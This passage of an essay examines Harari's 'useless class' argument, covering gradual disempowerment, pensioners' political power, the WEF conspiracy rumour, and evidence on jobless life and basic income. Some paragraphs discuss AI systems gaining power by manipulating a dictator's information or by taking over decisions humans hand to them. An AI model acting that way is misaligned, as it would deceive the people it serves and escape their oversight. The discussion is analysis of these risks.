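Readers raised other doubts when Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong. One rejected the standard account of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for institutions alone to explain their different outcomes. Another thought economic pressure was too weak and slow to be the main danger, and worried more about coups, propaganda and lobbying that use AI. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. That seems right, but if lost jobs matter because they make it easier to seize power, a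 government could guard against the seizure directly.

### People who vote but don't work

Pensioners are a counterexample to Harari's argument. Few employers and no armies need them, yet rich democracies support them generously and politicians hesitate to cut their pensions. Their votes count as much as anyone's, and so would the votes of unemployable people.

But pensioners have allies whom a useless class might lack. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have reasons to pay for pensions. If hardly anyone worked, the money would have to come from the owners of the machines, who would not expect to need the same support later. So although pensioners can keep political power without economic leverage, a whole population might not be able to.

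The US midterm elections of November 2026 are evidence that voters still matter. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups campaigning for AI safety did well, although AI seems to have decided few races. Money did not simply buy the result, but most of these voters still lived in an economy that needed workers, so the election can't show how much votes would matter in one that didn't.

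Harari thinks people with no leverage would depend on the goodwill of a small elite for support. That support might last for decades in a country like Britain, with its humanist beliefs and welfare state, but he thinks that in a crisis such as a climate catastrophe the elite would be tempted to "toss you overboard". This assumes that the elite can overrule the voters, which is the point in dispute. In the *Atlantic* essay he tries to justify this assumption by suggesting that elections might survive as a facade while whoever controls the technology manipulates how people feel. If that manipulation failed, an elite without goodwill would still have to win elections.

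Harari worries more about large developing countries. He compares India, China, South Africa and Brazil to a train, with elites enjoying first-class health care and education while hundreds of millions crowd into third class. In the 20th century, the elites had to improve the third-class carriages because they needed the passengers as workers and soldiers. In the 21st, Harari fears, the most efficient and ruthless strategy may be to uncouple those carriages and race ahead. In his example, Brazil might gain more from a few upgraded "superhumans" than from millions of healthy labourers when competing with South Korea. His comparison leaves out that many of the third-class passengers in India, South Africa and Brazil also vote.

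### Losing power without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose political power even without a ruthless elite. In its account, people influence institutions deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, but also unintentionally, because economies and states can't function unless people take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintentional influence may matter more, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

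They trace people's influence over the state through taxes, the security forces and the law. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse to shoot. Automated forces would remove that check. Officials and judges also use discretion when they apply the law, and people would lose some of that protection if AI systems drafted and interpreted laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Competition would push governments to accept these changes, since a state that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind its rivals.

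Their argument also points to a problem with the remedy Harari had in mind for Sweden. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes, which gives the government leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A basic income would be only as secure as the political rights that protect it, though that doesn't make it a bad idea.

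They differ from Harari most over who ends up in control. Harari expects owners to gain power as everyone else loses it. Kulveit and colleagues think that owners and politicians might also hand over decisions to AI systems, one at a time, until no human is really in charge. Drago and Laine are closer to Harari, since they expect humans to control the most powerful companies and states, at least for a while.

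Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios put up little meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and changes in what people think of AI. The midterms are a small example of this second kind. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this doesn't show the companies would win. But resistance is easiest while people still have jobs, taxes and strikes to bargain with, so it matters a great deal whether it comes early.

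### From the owners of AI to AI itself

Harari had already considered in 2017 that the elite might lose power too. Near the end of the *Guardian* essay, he wrote that authority might first pass from the masses to the few who own the algorithms, and later from humans to the algorithms themselves. Once AI was smarter than the elite, all of humanity could become redundant. A year later, in the *Atlantic*, he played down the danger that AI would disobey people. He told readers to fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters, and described it as a tool and a weapon. He still expected people to hand over more and more decisions because they trusted the algorithms.

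In *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, Harari stops treating AI as a tool and calls it an agent, because it can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. He had expected AI to strengthen dictators, but he now sees them as vulnerable to it. He gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for his information. An AI that controlled a dictator's information would have to manipulate only one person, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past courts, parliaments and newspapers.

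In interviews in 2025, Harari often called it a paradox that the people racing to build powerful AI say they can't slow down because they don't trust their human rivals, yet expect to be able to trust the machines. At Davos in January 2026, he asked whether governments would recognise AI systems as legal persons, which could own property and run companies without a human owner.

This changes his political argument more than he acknowledges. In the 2017 version, the drivers lose their power to billionaires, and a government that still answered to voters could tax those billionaires or break up their company. If the AI system itself held the power, the billionaires would be in much the same position as the drivers.

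## Is "useless" a fair word, and would life without work lack meaning?

Harari's "useless class" would include a woman who looks after her grandchildren and a sick neighbour if no employer or state needed her. The obvious objection is that he calls people useless when they are useless only to employers and states.

His Davos qualification, that such people are not useless to their friends and family, answers part of this. It means that people are useless only to particular institutions, and nobody is useless in general. *Homo Deus* is harder to defend, because it describes people "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value", and employers and states don't decide what has artistic value. A song that a father writes for his daughter doesn't lose its value to her because a machine writes better songs. Harari also asks what is so sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days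 on artificial experiences, although in context he is raising a question he thinks liberals would struggle to answer, not giving his own verdict.

The qualification shows that Harari isn't denying anyone's human worth, but "useless" is still a poor word because people repeat it without the qualification. "Unneeded by employers" would make the same economic claim without the insult. Harari defends his wording in *Frequently Asked Questions*, where he writes that he coined "deliberately-provocative phrases" to draw attention to the danger. That is a reason to use the word as a warning, but it doesn't make the description accurate.

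"Useless" can mislead even in economic terms. In *If Women Counted* (1988), Marilyn Waring criticised national accounts for leaving out unpaid housework and child care, which every employer relies on for its future workers. Harari partly accepts the point. In a 2022 interview quoted by The Journal, an Irish news site, he said his dystopian scenarios might never come true if societies treated raising children and building communities as important jobs and paid for them. If paying for this work could empty the useless class, its members were already doing useful work without pay.

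### Surplus, superfluous, wasted

Earlier writers also looked for a word for people whom an economy or a state doesn't need. In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote of a "relative surplus population". He argued that machines and investment create more workers than employers can profitably use at a given moment. These workers are surplus to what employers want, rather than to what the land can feed, as Thomas Malthus had feared. Marx blamed capitalism and called these workers an industrial reserve army. He thought employers gained from them because they hold down other workers' wages and can be hired in the next boom. Employers would never intend to hire Harari's useless class, even in a boom.

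In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), Hannah Arendt wrote about people made "superfluous" by economic upheaval, by states that stripped minorities of their citizenship, and finally by totalitarian regimes that treated whole populations as disposable. She warned that governments could still be tempted to treat people this way after those regimes fell, wherever misery seemed impossible to relieve decently.

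Zygmunt Bauman's *Wasted Lives* (2004) blames modernisation for making people redundant, because it destroys old livelihoods and shuts out people who don't fit the new order. Europe used to send many of them to its colonies, but no places are left to send them. Bauman also draws a distinction close to Harari's between the unemployed and the unemployable. He writes that an unemployed person expects to be called back to work, whereas a redundant person does not.

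Calling people "surplus" raises the question of what they are surplus to, and calling them "wasted" implies that somebody wasted them. "Useless" sounds like a trait of the person, as if the truck driver himself had deteriorated.

### Technology, or the people who own it?

Critics also say that Harari presents the decisions of owners and governments as the work of technology. A hostile essay in New Politics, an American socialist journal, cites a passage in *Homo Deus* about Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, who hopes to live forever. Harari argues that readers should take Thiel seriously because he is so successful and rich, and then turns Thiel's wish into a forecast by declaring that "equality is out – immortality is in". The essay also notes that Harari treats Facebook's tax avoidance gently in *21 Lessons*, where he hopes the company will adopt a better tax policy while remaining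 profitable.

These passages show a deferential tone more than a theory of history, and the essay's conclusion that Harari is a "lackey" for the powerful goes well beyond them. But Harari has shared the worry. He told the New York Times in 2018 that one possible reason Silicon Valley's chief executives had embraced him despite his warnings was that his message "is not threatening".

Harari thinks the outcome is open. He answers the charge of determinism by arguing that the same technology can serve very different societies, as it has in North and South Korea. In the best case he imagines, profits from AI pay for education and services for everyone, and surveillance is used to detect government corruption rather than to monitor citizens.

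It leaves open who is responsible for the outcome, though. In the same set of answers, Harari writes that the source of the problem is "the dangerous potential of new technologies", not any particular group. But a company decides whether to replace its drivers, and a government decides whether to tax the savings. Competition may leave the company little choice, since a rival that automates can undercut it, but the government has more. Harari calls for everyone to unite against a common threat, yet some people would profit from the arrangement he fears.

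Electe's company newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* extends the complaint to his more recent description of AI as an agent, arguing that this description absolves the people who make the decisions. That seems unfair, because the newsletter itself reports that Harari wants mandatory safety tests before AI products reach the public, and such tests would put the duty on the companies.

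### How a warning became a "plan"

In June 2020 the World Economic Forum launched the Great Reset, a programme for recovering from the pandemic. Conspiracy theorists claimed that a global elite had planned the pandemic to reduce the population. Harari had given speeches at Davos in 2018 and 2020, and the theorists soon cited his old remarks about useless people as evidence of the plot.

Mind Matters' *A Great Reset Historian Muses on What To Do With "Useless" People* presented some of Harari's remarks in 2022 as what an adviser to the World Economic Forum had told the world's most influential people "last April". Harari had made them in a conversation with Kahneman in March 2015. A clip of the conversation was still circulating in November 2023, when an Instagram video described it as the Forum's current plan. Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic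 Forum'*, compared the video with the full conversation. The video included Harari's guess that "drugs and computer games" would keep people occupied. Just before this he had admitted that he had no solution, and just after it he called the idea "just a wild guess", but the video left out both remarks.

A second clip came from the interview in which Harari suggested paying parents. He said that Roosevelt, Hitler and Stalin all needed millions of workers and soldiers, whereas now "we just don't need the vast majority of the population". Malashenko (2022) reported in *'Evil WEF Leader' Was NOT Caught Planning 'Mass Extinction Event'* that the website NewsPunch presented the clip in October 2022 as proof of a planned "mass extinction event". By December 2023, a blog called the World Innovation Foundation (2023) was claiming Harari had said that the useless class "needs to be eliminated".

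He said nothing of the kind in either conversation, and he has no position at the Forum that would let him carry out a plan. The Australian news agency AAP looked into his role while checking a different rumour, that the Forum wanted AI to rewrite the Bible. Summers (2023), in *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*, found that he had no formal role there, and cited a Forum spokesman who said Harari was neither an adviser nor an employee.

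The rumour is false, but Harari's phrasing made it easier to spread. He asked Kahneman what to do with "all these useless people", and in the later interview he talked about who "we" need. Both phrases seem to place him among the people in charge, talking about everyone else.

### Drugs, games and religion

Harari has argued both sides of whether a life without work could be good, and may have changed his mind. In *Homo Deus* he expects technology to make it possible to feed everyone, and suggests that drugs and virtual worlds might keep people content. But he thinks this would deal a "mortal blow" to the liberal belief that human experience is sacred. Smith reported that at his London talk in 2016, Harari responded to the idea that people could play football, read poetry and discuss philosophy by asking where the meaning would be in such a life.

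He gave a more comforting answer in *The Guardian* on 8 May 2017, in an essay called *The meaning of life in a world without work*. He wrote that people need purposeful activities or they go crazy, and that computer games could provide them. To readers who find this tragic, he replied that people have played virtual-reality games for thousands of years and called them religions. He compared hunting Pokémon on a smartphone with his nephew to visiting Jerusalem, where a visitor without a holy book sees only stones and buildings. In his account, believers follow invented rules and collect points in the hope of reaching the next level, heaven, and shoppers collect points by buying cars and holidays. If people create meaning in their own heads, he argued, they can do it without a job.

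John Danaher, an Irish philosopher who has written about life after work, answered Harari in a 2017 essay republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Danaher pointed out that believers don't experience their religion as a game. They think God made the rules and that heaven exists. Harari's description is that of an outsider who has seen through religion, and if it is correct, it should make religion less meaningful to believers. People in a virtual world would know they were playing, so the meaning people find in religion is poor evidence that they would find it in games.

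Danaher also thought Harari used the word "game" too loosely, since people can compete for things that matter in themselves, such as knowledge. He preferred the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition, in which a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A swimmer in a 100-metre race, for example, could go faster with flippers, but the rules forbid them. This definition raises the question of whether people can still lead meaningful lives when they know their obstacles are unnecessary.

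Balinese cockfights, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described as "deep play", give Harari better evidence on that question. Everyone knew the fights were games, yet they affected people's standing so much that the Balinese kept holding them after the government banned them. Danaher found this example more persuasive, and football or golf would also illustrate the point. He still had a doubt, because the Balinese also had families, jobs and other projects. Nobody has seen what happens to deep play when people have little else in their lives.

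Danaher did think Harari was right to question the line between virtual and real. A player's friendships, skills and emotions are real even if the game world isn't. This weakens the case for pitying people who spend their time in games, though the argument is strongest for games people play together and doesn't apply to drugs.

### What people without jobs report

Harari's strongest example of a meaningful life without work in the *Guardian* essay is that of ultra-Orthodox men in Israel. Many never do paid work and spend their lives studying scripture, supported by their wives' wages and government subsidies. They are poor, yet he writes that they report more satisfaction with life than any other group of Israelis in survey after survey.

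The example shows that a man can be content without a job, but not that most people would be, because these men have a demanding occupation that their community honours above almost any paid one. The example also conflicts with Harari's political argument. Men who study full time are neither workers nor, in most cases, soldiers, but their parties have joined many Israeli governments and bargained for the subsidies. However, they have done so in a country where most other adults work and pay taxes.

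Most people become much less happy when they lose their jobs. When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people had more free time but did less with it, borrowing about half as many library books as before. Jahoda later argued that a job also provides a timetable, social contact, status and a shared purpose, which people miss even if another income replaces the wage.

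Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from what others expect. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb tracked Germans as they retired. People who retired from a job stayed about as satisfied with life as before. Long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied, although they still had no work, because they were no longer expected to have a job. If nobody had a job, nobody would fall short of that expectation, so the unhappiness of today's unemployed may be a misleading guide to how people would feel in Harari's future.

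But an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh suggests that changing the norm would not be enough. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some of 745 refugees paid work and others the same money without requiring work, in camps where few people could get jobs. The work improved well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This doesn't prove that people need employment itself, because the refugees had few other ways to fill their days and another group activity, such as a choir or a football club, might also have helped.

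Trials of basic income can't answer the question either, because the participants lived among neighbours who worked and knew the payments would end. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found work. Recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 in a comparison group, though fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey. In a longer and more generous American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

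### Who would pay, and for what?

In *21 Lessons*, Harari supports the idea of universal basic income but asks what "universal" and "basic" mean. So far, national or local governments have run such schemes, and a payment to every American would not help the Bangladeshi textile workers Harari worries about.

Bangladesh has about four million garment workers, the group in Harari's example. Paying each of them $1,000 a year would cost $4 billion, or about 2.5 percent of the combined 2024 profits of Amazon and Google's parent company. Paying that much to each of the country's roughly 170 million people would cost more than all of those profits. Supporting the garment workers is therefore affordable, and the obstacle is political. Paying everyone in poor countries would require a far larger source of money.

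"Basic" is just as hard to define. Harari asks whether basic education means six years of primary school or everything up to a doctorate, and whether basic health care would include treatments that slow ageing, if they existed. He also thinks people judge their lives by their expectations and by what others have, so a payment that keeps everyone fed could still leave them miserable beside a much richer elite. Gasarch, a computer scientist, objects in *Notes on 21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, citing his own experience. He doesn't care when newly hired professors earn nearly as much as he does, though he allows that having two incomes and no children may help.

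Harari's proposal to pay people for raising children and building communities fits the results of the refugee experiment better than an unconditional payment does, because it gives people something to do that others recognise as work. But an official would have to decide which parents and community projects deserved the money, so people would again depend on being judged useful.
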